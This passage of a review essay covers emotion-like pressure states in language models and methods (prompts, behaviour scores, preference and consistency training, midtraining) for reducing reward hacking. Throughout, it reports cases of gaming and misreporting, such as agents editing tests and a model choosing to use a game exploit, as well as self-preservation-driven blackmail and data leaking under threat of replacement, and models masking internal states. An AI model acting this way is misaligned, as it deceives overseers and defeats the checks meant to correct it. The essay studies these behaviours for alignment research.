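4. Decide and explain. It reports that the tests contradict each other.
5. Rate its confidence. It says it is 95% sure.

The third step is most likely to prevent cheating, and it requires only careful reading. The agent does not have to detect anything about its internal state.

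Wang and Zhao tested the method on four models, including GPT-4, with ten sets of language-understanding problems, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Average performance was 4.8% to 6.4% better, in relative terms, than when they told the models to think step by step. Wang and Zhao reported the best result from several rounds of experiments, which may overstate the method's benefit. They did not test whether the method prevents cheating.

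*Think²* (2026) criticises the method for using the same steps and the same amount of computation on every task. A newer system, in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), adjusts the effort to the problem. The model judges whether it is likely to know the answer, attempts the problem, and then rates its confidence. It has to commit to an answer before rating its confidence, so that it can't adjust the answer to fit the rating. The surrounding program uses these judgments to decide whether the model should try again or stop.

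An advantage of this design is that a coding agent doesn't have to act on its own warning. A program could end the run after several low ratings, even if the agent would have gone on to edit the test file. But the ratings have to be accurate, and according to *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, a model's confidence in its solution depends more on surface features such as length and fluency than on whether the solution is correct.

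Prasad and colleagues tested a self-check against cheating. They kept the rule about shortcuts and made four agents label each experiment "valid", "invalid" or "unsure", with a one-line explanation. They also told the agents never to keep an experiment they had labelled invalid. Among runs where the agent recorded at least one experiment, reward hacking occurred in 56.3% of those with the labels and 55.6% of those without. Only 71 runs used the labels, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

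The idea had looked promising in a pilot study, where Claude Opus 4.6 was training another model. It cheated in two of three runs without instructions to keep a record, and in none of three when one added line asked it to log its experiments. A similar effect did not appear in the larger study, which is a good reason not to rely on a prompt that has worked in only a handful of runs.

These labels described experiments, not the agent's condition, so an agent could label every experiment accurately and still miss a rise in pressure. Asking it to think longer also doesn't guarantee that it will think about the right thing. In one of Roth and colleagues' Wordle games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined the game's code, identified what it called "a critical exploit", and decided to use it.

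### Showing it a measure of its own behaviour

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that works over weeks, keeps its memories between conversations, and receives a short report on itself in every cycle of work. One line of the report gives scores for desperation, calm, confidence, frustration and overall pressure. The idea came partly from Anthropic's finding that desperation contributes to reward hacking, but Springdrift calculates the scores from a record of the agent's actions and their results, not from the model's activations.

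The desperation score rises when the agent retries a failed tool, when safety filters block its actions, and when failures occur in several consecutive cycles. It rises most when a filter rejects finished replies, which can add 30, 55 or 80 points as rejections accumulate. Brady reasons that an agent is most likely to look for a shortcut when it has finished its work but can't deliver it.

The calm score changes slowly, because the latest cycle has a weight of only 15%. If the score is 85 and the latest cycle would score 65 on its own, the new score is 0.85 × 85 + 0.15 × 65 = 82. A single bad cycle therefore has little effect, while a long series of them gradually brings the score down. The overall score is a weighted sum:

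pressure = 0.45 × desperation + 0.25 × frustration + 0.15 × (100 − confidence) + 0.15 × (100 − calm)

With desperation at 80, frustration at 40, confidence at 50 and calm at 83, pressure is about 56.

When the scores are high, the agent can choose from seven optional responses, including reducing the task to its smallest safe part, writing down what it knows and has tried, asking the operator for help, and doing nothing. Brady based the list mainly on Stoic philosophy, in which people concentrate on what they can control. For example, a coding agent can control its program and its report, but not whether the tests agree.

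The agent cannot loosen its own safety filters. Brady tried linking the filters' thresholds to the scores, but removed the link because an agent under pressure could have weakened the checks on its behaviour.

Brady describes an episode in April 2026 when a bug made the filter on finished replies reject everything the agent wrote, even one-word acknowledgements. The agent's desperation score rose from 0 to 80 in two cycles, while its calm score stayed at 83. The agent correctly identified the filter as the problem in its log, and the operator fixed it. The scores made the failure easier to see, but Brady says they did not resolve it.

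This episode does not show that seeing the scores made the agent behave better. The agent had no obvious opportunity to cheat, and there was no comparison with an agent that couldn't see the scores. All the evidence comes from one agent with one operator, and Brady did not test what happens when individual parts of the system are removed.

The scores also can't detect pressure that doesn't show in behaviour. An agent could be under strong internal pressure, but its desperation score would stay low as long as its tools worked and its replies passed every filter. The coding agent's score might stay low even after eight failures if the system counts a test run that finishes and reports an error as a successful use of the tool.

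Even an accurate score would not count as noticing in the sense used here, because the agent gets the information from text, much as a person might learn from a watch that their heart is racing. The score could still be useful, and a developer with access to activations could improve on it by showing the agent the reading of a task-badness probe. The agent would then have information about its internal state, though it would be relying on the probe to detect that state.

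### Giving it an honest way out

Some of the best results come from giving models an honest way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit the phrase "flag_for_human_intervention", OpenAI's models cheated far less, and the option caused only a relatively small loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks. The size of that loss matters because an agent with an easy exit might give up on tasks that are difficult but solvable.

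An exit could reduce cheating by giving the agent a permitted action when no honest program can pass, or by preventing the long series of failures in which pressure might build. In Gross's terms, the developer has modified the situation so that the agent has less to regulate. Zhong and colleagues didn't measure the agents' internal states, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

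The option didn't help Claude Opus 4.1, which didn't take it. To use it, an agent has to recognise that the task is flawed and prefer reporting the flaw to passing. Ozer and Nti's guidance may have worked so well because it covered both, telling agents which source to trust and what to do next.

Other instructions in a prompt can also undermine permission to admit failure. The agents in *BAITBENCH* could report a problem in their final write-up, but their instructions also told them never to stop and ask whether to continue, and to "think harder" if they ran out of ideas. Prasad and colleagues did not test whether removing those lines would reduce reward hacking. A developer who wants an agent to admit failure should at least check that the rest of the prompt doesn't forbid it.

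### Why a successful prompt does not show noticing

If one of these prompts stops the coding agent from editing its tests, the agent may have noticed that it was under pressure and responded to that. But the prompt may also have lowered the pressure directly, or the agent may have just followed an instruction. The last possibility would explain why Ozer and Nti's guidance worked equally well with and without pressure.

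Prompts might help models notice their own internal states, since a document about introspection helped some models detect injected concepts. But the experiments on cheating in this section did not measure internal states, so they can't show whether their prompts improved noticing.

A prompt to stop and think may help for reasons other than the content of the thinking. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the employee a raise. The models recommended honesty more often when they reasoned first, and in general, the longer they reasoned, the more honest they became.

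If the reasoning persuaded the models, a reader should be able to predict their choices from it. Yuan and colleagues gave another model, Gemini 3 Flash, examples of Gemma's reasoning, cut off before the decision. Gemini correctly predicted 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the deceptive ones. Half the examples were of each kind, so it was right about 75% of the time overall. The reasoning was therefore more predictive than the researchers suggest when they describe the 53% figure as no better than chance. Still, many deceptive choices followed reasoning that gave no clear sign of them.

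The researchers also changed the models' answers without asking for extra reflection. They reworded the question, sampled a new response, or added random noise to the activations. All three turned deceptive answers into honest ones much more often than the reverse. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers are less stable, so almost any disturbance tends to move a model back towards honesty, and that reasoning increases honesty partly for the same reason.

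These were single decisions about imaginary situations, and a coding agent that has already failed eight times may behave differently. For that agent, editing the test might be the stable choice, and then the same disturbance would do harm. But if the explanation is right, telling an agent to pause and examine itself could improve its conduct even if it found nothing. A fair test of such a prompt would compare it with one that makes the agent write just as much about something else.

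## Training models to stay steady when they fail

Whoever writes a prompt has to anticipate the problem, but training could make an agent steadier in situations that nobody anticipated. It could do this by removing the agent's reaction to failure or by teaching the agent to handle it. Only the second is regulation, in the way that a student regulates an emotion by noticing their nerves before an exam and carrying on working, while a student who never gets nervous has nothing to regulate. Most of the methods that researchers have tried aim to remove the reaction, and some also remove things the agent needs.

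### Where Gemma's frustration comes from

Much of this work uses Google's Gemma models because they react strongly to failure. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models unsolvable puzzles, simple questions and ordinary user requests, then rejected every answer. Another model rated the negative emotion in each reply from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counted as high frustration. More than 70% of Gemma 3 27B's eight-turn conversations reached that level, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it was breaking down and added over a hundred sad-face symbols.

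The difference between model families seems to come from post-training. Soligo and colleagues cut off 20 of Gemma's frustrated replies, either near the start or where the emotional language began, and had a second model paraphrase these openings to remove Gemma's style. Versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo from before and after post-training then continued them. The three models behaved similarly before post-training, which made Gemma more prone to frustration and the other two less so. When the opening contained no emotion, 6% of the post-trained Gemma's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 2% before post-training and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. Ordinary post-training can therefore reduce this reaction, but Soligo and colleagues had no access to the details of Google's training and couldn't tell which part of it made Gemma more prone to frustration.

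In other tests by the same team, Gemma's frustration almost disappeared when the user answered "Ok" instead of rejecting its work, even on puzzles it had plainly not solved. Hiding Gemma's earlier replies from it also reduced the frustration a lot. Gemma therefore seems to react more to being told it is wrong and to rereading its own increasingly upset replies than to not having a solution. For a coding agent, a failed test is equivalent to the user's rejection.

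### Rewarding calmer replies

To train Gemma not to get frustrated, Soligo and colleagues first needed examples of it staying calm. They added reassurance to the prompts, such as that finding a solution and proving there is none "are both wins". This lowered Gemma's average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its replies still showed high frustration. They kept only conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1, and deleted the reassurance so that Gemma would learn to stay calm without it.

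They then paired 280 calm replies with frustrated replies to the same puzzles at the same point in the conversation, and trained Gemma by direct preference optimisation. This method compares how far training has moved the probability of each reply from its value in the original model:

margin = log [*P*(calm) / *P*₀(calm)] − log [*P*(frustrated) / *P*₀(frustrated)]

Here *P* is a reply's probability under the current model and *P*₀ is its probability under the original one. Training increases the margin. If the calm reply becomes twice as likely and the frustrated one half as likely, the margin goes from 0 to log 4, or about 1.4. The formula does not depend on whether either reply is correct.

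After one pass of training on the 280 pairs, Gemma's share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, averaged over all the tests. The pairs contained only number puzzles, and two thirds of their frustrated replies were mild, scoring 3. The effect still carried over to simple questions, ordinary requests and longer conversations. Gemma did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional understanding.

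Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies, mixed with ordinary training data, but its frustration did not fall. Fine-tuning on a second set of replies, written in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher, slightly increased it. After this training, Gemma's average reply to one group of puzzles grew from 447 words to 1,074, and the researchers suspect that the longer replies gave it more room to express emotion. Preference training may have worked better because it also trains the model directly against frustrated replies.

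The successful training prevented frustration without teaching Gemma to recover from it. The researchers had the models continue the openings of extremely distressed replies. The newly trained Gemma was still highly frustrated in 38% of its continuations, about the same as the version from before post-training. None of the models recovered consistently. If a coding agent with this training still became desperate, perhaps because its task was unlike anything in the training data, it might be no better at recovering than before.

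### Whether the internal state changed too

Soligo and colleagues worried that Gemma might have learned to hide its frustration, so they looked for changes inside the network. They repeated the training but adjusted only some of the layers each time. Adjusting only the layers from the 40th onwards had little effect, while adjusting only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as adjusting all of them. If the training had only changed Gemma's choice of words, adjusting the later layers should have been enough.

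The researchers also used a list of about 1,200 words to measure how strongly activations in the middle layers favoured words for six basic emotions. Both versions of Gemma processed the same frustrated conversation, so the trained version's own calmer wording can't explain any difference between them. Anger averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal in the original by the end of the first reply, while no negative emotion went above 0.2 in the trained version.

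This is fairly good evidence that the training changed more than Gemma's wording. But the measure depends on how likely the activations make emotional words, and the training had taught Gemma to avoid such words. A part of the state that affects decisions without making emotional words more likely could have survived. Soligo and colleagues also didn't measure cheating, which is what matters most for the coding agent. They consider their fix much worse than post-training that avoids the problem in the first place, and warn that in a more capable model the same method could leave hidden states that still affect behaviour.

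### Answering as if nobody had objected

In *Gemma Gets Help* (April 2026), Shah extended the rejections to 20 turns and told Gemma it could delete itself by writing a certain command. By the last turn, Gemma had used the command in 49% of conversations about puzzles and 36% of those about ordinary requests. It almost never did so when the user accepted its answers.

Shah first tried to solve the problem by changing the conversation. Insults made Gemma no more frustrated than neutral rejections did. Encouragement such as "Great effort!" cut self-deletion on puzzles to about a quarter, but Gemma was more frustrated than usual in the conversations that lasted to turn 20. Shah compares this to a pressure cooker. A simpler explanation is that self-deletion ends a conversation, so when there is less of it, more of the conversations in which Gemma is most frustrated last to turn 20 and raise the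 average.

Shah took conversations in which Gemma was already frustrated and rewrote all its earlier replies, either to make them calm or to fill them with positive self-talk. Frustration returned within five to seven more rejections. Jhaveri and colleagues prompted Gemma with 32 examples of calm replies to complaints, but this produced negative emotion instead. These results count against the idea that an agent could steady itself by writing calm remarks into its own context. But the self-talk in Shah's rewrites was general encouragement, such as calling a challenge "a great opportunity to think deeply". A remark that explains why the tests keep failing might keep the agent steady for longer, because the next failure would confirm the explanation.

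Shah then used consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the plain one. The training data came from 1,868 replies by Gemma that had scored 5 or more for frustration. Shah kept the full history of rejections before each reply but replaced the reply itself with the answer Gemma gave to the original question without that history, sometimes after editing the answer's tone. Gemma therefore learned from its own unpressured behaviour, and nobody had to write target answers.

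In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared this method with fine-tuning on general instructions and with three versions that match the model's internal processing instead of its replies. The table shows the share of replies with high frustration at turn 20 and the share of conversations in which Gemma had deleted itself by then.

| Training | High frustration, requests | High frustration, puzzles | Self-deletion, requests | Self-deletion, puzzles |
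|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 89% | 42% | 47% |
| General instructions | 78% | 47% | 18% | 9% |
| Match the calm reply | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Match activations between layers | 90% | 87% | 45% | 39% |
| Match attention patterns | 85% | 91% | 37% | 43% |
| Match activations within layers | 89% | 95% | 32% | 36% |

Matching the reply almost eliminated both problems. Matching the internal activations to those from a calmer conversation made Gemma more frustrated on ordinary requests and gave no clear benefit on puzzles. Gautam and colleagues explain that these methods were designed for a short misleading phrase attached to a question. A 20-turn conversation is mostly rejected answers and rejections, which have no counterpart in the plain question. The methods also act equally on every part of the activations, although desperation may occupy only a small part.

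The successful version has a different weakness. It teaches Gemma to answer as if the rejections had never happened. In one of Shah's examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. After 13 rejections, the original Gemma deleted itself, while the trained one worked through the algebra again and repeated that the ball costs 5 cents. Ignoring the user's objections was sensible because the answer was right and the objections contained no information. But an error message from a failed test does contain information, and a coding agent that responded to its ninth failure exactly as it had to its first would be calm but would have learned nothing from the previous eight. Gautam and colleagues did not test whether the trained Gemma still accepts a valid correction.

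The researchers found that the training had side effects. Misleading arguments biased the trained Gemma's answers 14.4 percentage points more often, perhaps because it had learned to engage politely instead of pushing back. It also became more likely to adopt a persona when the researchers placed facts about someone such as Hitler after a question. Its average score for giving acceptable answers across five such figures fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100.

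The training's effect on harmful requests is uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. The main text reports that attacks succeeded 49% of the time before the training and 87% after it. The appendix reports that Gemma refused 49% of harmful requests before the training and 87% after it, which would be a large improvement. The appendix is probably right, because it describes the test in more detail and Shah also reports the figures as refusal rates. A developer who wants to use the method should still repeat the test.

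### Making a bad habit more consistent

Consistency training depends on the model behaving well when it isn't under pressure. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) examined what happens when the model misbehaves even without pressure. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in particular ways, such as reward hacking or agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic, then applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 of these models.

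The kind of training Shah used reduced reward hacking by 48.5 percentage points on average. It also increased agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, although the results varied so much between runs that the increase could be chance. The version that matches activations increased agreement with wrong answers by 18.8 points, a statistically clear result.

Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how stable the bad behaviour is. Their reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways, so training them to be consistent tended to disrupt the cheating. Their flattering models validated and praised in much the same way every time, so the training examples taken from their own answers already contained the flattery.

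Training models on their own answers, with no comparison or selection, also reduced cheating by 7.1 points on average, so part of the benefit did not come from consistency. The harm was smaller in models that had already been through post-training. Averaged over the methods, agreement with wrong answers rose by 19.8 points in an unfinished Llama model and hardly changed in the finished version. Reward hacking increased in the few runs with much larger models. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting stable faults before using consistency training, then testing the model again at the size the developer intends to release.

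The coding agent could easily have a fault of this kind. Ozer and Nti found that some models often cheat on contradictory tests even without pressure. If a developer used such a model's unpressured behaviour as the training target, the resulting agent might stay calm but still edit the test file on its first attempt.

### Keeping the ability to see mistakes

Jhaveri and colleagues compared several ways of reducing Gemma's frustration and checked whether the model could still correct errors. For each scenario, they measured how much the stressful element raised the frustration score relative to a matched conversation without it. Rejection raised the original Gemma's score by 2.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the setting.

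One group of models trained on Gemma's own maths solutions. The narration was either calm or neutral, and some versions included review episodes, in which Gemma fixes a planted error. Another model learned to be a joyful character. The last model trained on 15,172 documents about an invented research field called "long-horizon attempt dynamics". These documents present failed attempts as a normal part of long projects, most common near the start.

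To test error correction, the researchers gave each model the start of a solution containing one wrong value and checked whether the model repaired the mistake as it continued. The table shows changes from the original Gemma, with repairs in percentage points. The ranges come from repeated training runs.

| Training | Rise in frustration | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions with review | −1.78 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
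| Neutral solutions with review | −1.20 | about the same |
| Calm solutions without review | −1.18 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful character | −2.11 | −5.2 |
| Documents reframing failure | similar fall | −22.7 |

A calm tone made no significant difference. This is surprising if the training works by showing Gemma how a calm assistant sounds, but Soligo and colleagues also failed to reduce Gemma's frustration by having it imitate calm replies. Training Gemma on its own competent work may move it back towards its usual behaviour whatever the tone, much as Africa and Mani's models cheated less after training on their own answers. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

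The review episodes preserved error correction without making Gemma treat every solution as wrong. On correct solutions, it introduced a wrong value at most 2.5% of the time, though the share it flagged as needing a fix rose slightly, from 10% to between 12% and 16%.

The joyful character had the largest measured fall in frustration but noticed fewer problems. In a separate test with complete solutions, it caught 24.5% of the planted errors, while the original Gemma caught 40.5%. The model that had read the documents about failure did worst at repairs and also flagged 21% of correct solutions. If it had only become more tolerant of mistakes, it should have flagged fewer correct solutions, but it flagged twice as many, so it seems to have become worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Of the methods compared, these documents are the closest to reappraisal, and their effect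 resembles the danger Gross saw in unrealistic reappraisals.

An agent needs to register failure even if it can do without frustration. When a test fails, the agent has to check its code and, if the code is right, consider that the test may be wrong. Repeated failure is also its main evidence that the task may be impossible. An agent that no longer registers failure may even report success, as Qwen did when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted too much of its task-badness direction.

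Training that makes a model react less to rejection may also weaken its error correction. When Jhaveri and colleagues gave the models identical conversation histories, all of them misbehaved less than the original Gemma, but only the joyful-character model and the one trained on the failure documents also showed less of the extra misbehaviour that rejection causes. Those two models also lost error correction. Perhaps the training weakened a single signal that drives both the repairs and the rule-breaking. The comparison can't settle this, because it covers one Gemma model and the researchers trained each of those two versions only once.

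Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for a moderate range of states rather than the happiest possible model, since a model in a very positive state may agree and comply too readily. Of their methods, the review episodes come closest to teaching a model to handle failure, because the model encounters a mistake and responds usefully. But the mistakes were arithmetic errors that Gemma could fix, so the episodes gave it no practice at recognizing that a task has no solution and saying so.

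### Changing what a model reads first

All of these methods correct a model late in its training. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic propose starting much earlier by choosing pretraining data that includes examples of healthy emotional regulation, such as resilience under pressure. Claude seems to inherit its representations of emotions from pretraining, while post-training changes how active they are. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training made the representations of "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and those of "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. If a coding agent had learned in pretraining that people who fail repeatedly often pause, reconsider and ask for help, it might draw on those examples instead of desperation after its eighth attempt.

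This proposal is still untested. The nearest experiments train models on documents about good character in general, during a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning called midtraining. For *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a specification of how a model should behave when it faces replacement. The specification explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model should distrust the idea that ends justify means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage equanimity. They trained two Qwen models on documents discussing the specification, then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that followed it.

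The researchers tested the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced and have an opportunity to do harm, for example by leaking company data. Training on both the documents and the conversations reduced harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither alone reduced it nearly as much. Fine-tuning only on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. With far more of those conversations, though, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

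These effects are large, and they appeared in a situation much more complicated than the training conversations. They are the best evidence that teaching a model how to think about a threat can change how it acts when threatened. But Li and colleagues did not measure any internal states. The specification contains moral arguments as well as advice about equanimity, so the models may have learned better reasons not to leak data without becoming any calmer.

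OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is more discouraging. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, and another on documents about AI systems that choose to behave badly. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, as did a third trained on neither set. The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions closely related to their contents, but the three copies did not differ significantly on average in tests with agents, which included impossible coding tasks.

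Blackmail was a partial exception. The copy trained on stories about good behaviour blackmailed least, but the copy trained on stories about bad behaviour also blackmailed less than the one trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on any stories about AI safety may matter more than which choice the AI makes in them. OpenAI's documents described what AI systems did, whereas Li and colleagues' documents discussed principles and prepared the model for fine-tuning on the same principles, which may explain much of the difference in results.

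Another team trained a much larger open model, with 120 billion parameters, on documents based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, whose many themes include psychological stability, resilience, honesty and safety. The trained models blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a control model, and the difference persisted through two further rounds of fine-tuning. They also did better when a user put pressure on them over two turns or when two values conflicted, but those advantages disappeared after the first of those rounds.

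The researchers suggest that midtraining gives a model lasting default behaviour but not the ability to resist pressure within a conversation. The blackmail scenario complicates this, because the threat of replacement also puts pressure on the model. The researchers' fine-tuning was also far smaller than a commercial developer's. Still, a coding agent that has failed eight times would have to resist pressure within a conversation, and that is where the documents' effect was least durable.

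### What developers want from a steady model

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude's sense of security should not depend on approval, performance or avoiding mistakes. It wants Claude to be patient in its work and to moderate what it expresses, as a good professional would, but not to systematically suppress or mask internal states, including negative ones. Training that removes a reaction therefore doesn't quite match Anthropic's stated aim. When Claude meets an obstacle such as a failed test, Anthropic asks it to take care not to talk itself into cheating. Claude can report that it can't do the task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than getting around a safeguard.

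How a developer explains such rules may affect whether a model follows them. Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. After training on the rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules lowered this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules lowered it to 2%. An agent that knows why it shouldn't edit a test may be less likely to decide, after repeated failures, that the rule doesn't apply.

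The preference training that worked well on Gemma fits these aims poorly. It rewards replies for expressing less negative emotion, so it favors a reply that calmly repeats a wrong answer over one that says, with some frustration, that the puzzle can't be solved. It also risks teaching the concealment that Sofroniew and colleagues warned about.

A developer could keep the method and change the pairs. In each pair, both replies would admit that eight attempts have failed and that the current approach isn't working. The preferred reply would then report the contradiction between the tests, and the other would edit the test file. In pairs from difficult but solvable tasks, the preferred reply would keep working, so that the agent didn't learn to give up whenever it struggled. Because both replies would be equally frank about the failure, the training would reward what the agent does next and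 give it no reason to hide how the work is going.

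## How to tell real regulation from a calm manner

Suppose a developer trains an agent on pairs like these, then gives it the contradictory tests for the number 7. After eight failures, the agent calmly writes that no program can pass both tests, then stops. That is the right outcome, but the agent could have reached it in four ways.

A calm response to failure can have several explanations. Training may have removed the agent's reaction to failure, so the pressure state never arose. The state may have arisen without showing in the text, in which case it could still push the agent towards a shortcut on the next task. The agent may have followed a rule, such as "report contradictory tests", that works the same way at any level of pressure. The response is regulation only if the agent noticed the pressure and changed course because of it.

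A developer might accept any kind of good conduct, but would need to know which kind it was. A rule can't help in a situation it doesn't cover, and an agent that no longer reacts to failure may no longer recognise failure. An agent whose state is hidden is the worst case, because it remains likely to cheat and the developer has lost the warning signs.

### The warning about masking

Sofroniew and colleagues think developers are better off with models that visibly express states such as desperation than with models that learn to conceal them. Training a model not to express emotion may leave the underlying representations in place and teach it to mask them, which they call "a form of learned deception that could generalize in undesirable ways". A model rewarded for hiding desperation might become more likely to hide other things. They did not train a model to test this prediction. They did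 find that Claude's reasoning sometimes stayed composed while steering pushed it towards desperation, which shows that a model's tone can differ from its internal state.

Soligo and colleagues have the same worry about their own method. They are most cautious about training that targets a model's written reasoning, because it could remove a warning signal without addressing the cause.

An online commenter on *Gemma Needs Help* thought this worry was overstated. The commenter said a large body of research shows that training people to suppress angry, depressive or anxious thoughts usually helps them, even months later, while venting tends to make angry people angrier. Scientific American's *Suppressing an Onrush of Toxic Thoughts Might Improve Your Mental Health* describes one such study, in which Mamat and Anderson trained people, many of whom had mental health problems, to suppress their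 fears. The training improved the participants' mental health.

The two sides are mostly talking about different things. Mamat and Anderson's participants practised stopping a thought, which changes the person's mental state. Gross's students kept a straight face during the amputation film, which hid their disgust without reducing it. The commenter accepted this distinction and said that merely not voicing negative thoughts has mixed effects on people, but did not see how to separate stopping a thought from not voicing it in a language model, where the thinking seems to be the speech.

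Researchers can, at least in principle, tell real regulation from a calm manner because much of a model's processing never appears in the text it writes. But a training method that scores only the text rewards both equally, so a developer who uses one has to find out afterwards which the model learned.

### What each test can exclude

No single test separates all four possibilities. The table lists seven tests, along with what a good result on each would rule out and what it would leave open.

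| Test | Excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, self-report, probes and behaviour agree | A hidden state | No state, or a rule |
| The measured state predicts behaviour in new settings | A measure that works in only one situation | Good conduct that owes nothing to noticing |
| Original and trained models continue the same transcript | Calm that comes only from the model's own calmer text | No state, or a general rule |
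| The state changes while the text stays fixed | A rule that responds only to the text | A state that acts directly, without noticing |
| Placebo runs | Acting out an expected effect, or reacting to any disturbance | Inference from the text |
| Another model sees only the text | Self-reports inferred from the transcript | An accurate report that the agent does not act on |
| The agent has to recognise failures | Calm that comes from not registering failure | A hidden state, or a rule |

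Jhaveri and colleagues proposed the first three tests and applied them to Gemma 3 27B. They designed the tests to assess whether it is useful to attribute a welfare-like state to a model, not to detect regulation. But a study of regulation needs these tests too, because a model can't regulate a state it doesn't have.

### Whether the measures agree

Jhaveri and colleagues put Gemma in four stressful settings, each with a matched control. In one, a user rejected its answers to impossible puzzles, and in another, a user rejected its answers to ordinary requests. In a third, a second model played a user who dismissed Gemma's work and kept changing the requirements. In the last, a distressed user was in a crisis but didn't reject Gemma's answers.

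Every measure moved towards distress, but which setting was worst depended on the measure. Relative to the controls, Gemma's replies and the frustration probe both showed the most frustration on ordinary requests. Gemma's questionnaire answers were most negative with the user who kept changing the requirements, and the desperation probe rose most in the crisis. On the puzzles, the replies sounded very frustrated, but the frustration probe did not move significantly. Jhaveri and colleagues judge that Gemma passed this test only in part, and they think it has several related states rather than a single one.

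In the crisis result, the desperation probe may simply have been detecting the user's desperation, since emotion directions follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. Researchers testing whether an agent has calmed itself should therefore avoid tasks in which somebody else is upset.

Because the measures disagree, a fall in one also proves little. An agent could lower its frustration reading and remain as desperate as before. Even ratings of tone can be hard to interpret. One of the calm replies that Soligo and colleagues used for training scored 0 out of 10 for frustration, although Gemma wrote in it, "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase."

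### Whether the state predicts anything new

A measure of pressure should also predict behaviour in situations unlike those used to build it. Jhaveri and colleagues trained their probes on short accounts of setbacks that contained no misbehaviour, so the link they found between probe readings and rule-breaking is evidence in the probes' favour.

They still call this a partial pass. All the rule-breaking took place in conversations with rejection or matched neutral replies, so the setting was only partly new. The same effect did not appear in the arithmetic task or with steering.

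For the coding agent, the same idea suggests changing the kind of failure. If a developer trained it on contradictory tests, they could then give it a task that depends on a missing file or on a server that rejects every request. An agent that has only learned to report contradictory tests should do no better than before training. An agent that can notice rising pressure should still stop and reconsider, since the pressure could build in much the same way whatever causes the failures. But an agent that had learned a broader rule, such as "report anything that makes the task impossible", would also pass.

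### Continuing the same transcript

A trained model's calm replies become part of its later input, which alone may lower its internal readings for frustration and desperation. To rule this out, Jhaveri and colleagues recorded conversations in which the original Gemma received seven rejections, then had the original and trained versions continue from the same text. Every trained version had lower readings for both emotions and misbehaved less than the original. They count this as a pass for all the trained versions, because the training had changed more than tone.

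That result doesn't show what the lower misbehaviour had to do with pressure. For this, they repeated the comparison with conversations in which the user had given seven neutral replies, and subtracted:

change specific to rejection = change after rejections − change after neutral replies

The version trained on calm solutions with review episodes misbehaved 18.5 percentage points less often than the original after rejections. Only 3.8 of those points were specific to rejection, so it must also have misbehaved about 14.7 points less often after neutral replies. The table gives the figures for all five versions in percentage points, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

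| Training | Change after rejections | Change after neutral replies | Specific to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions with review | −18.5 | −14.7 | −3.8 |
| Neutral solutions with review | −16.3 | −18.3 | +2.0 |
| Calm solutions without review | −11.7 | −14.3 | +2.6 |
| Joyful character | −29.2 | −16.7 | −12.5 |
| Documents reframing failure | −39.1 | −20.4 | −18.7 |

A model that noticed pressure and corrected for it should improve most when it is under pressure. The version in the top row improved nearly as much when nobody had rejected anything, so it seems to have become better behaved in general.

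Before training, Gemma misbehaved in 64.7% of cases after rejections and in 49.2% after neutral replies. Training removed about 29% of the misbehaviour after rejections and 30% of it after neutral replies. A uniform 30% cut would produce a drop about 4.6 points larger after rejections, which would look specific to rejection but would occur only because there was more misbehaviour to remove. This is enough to explain the observed 3.8-point difference, and the margin of error for that difference includes zero.

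The fall in the internal readings is also too small to account for the improvement. Rejection raised Gemma's frustration reading by 1.21 standard deviations and its desperation reading by 1.42. Training on calm solutions with review lowered them by 0.42 and 0.25, so most of the rise remained. In the earlier analysis, the odds of misbehaviour were about 31% higher for each standard deviation on either probe. At that rate, the lower frustration would cut misbehaviour by about 2.6 percentage points and the lower desperation by about 1.5. Even together, these cuts are much smaller than the 18.5-point improvement. This estimate is crude because it treats a correlation as a cause, but it suggests that the training mostly worked in some other way.

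The joyful character's misbehaviour fell by 45% after rejections and 34% after neutral replies, so part of the improvement does seem specific to rejection. Rejection added 15.5 points of misbehaviour in the original model, only about 3 in the joyful version, and none in the version trained on documents about failure.

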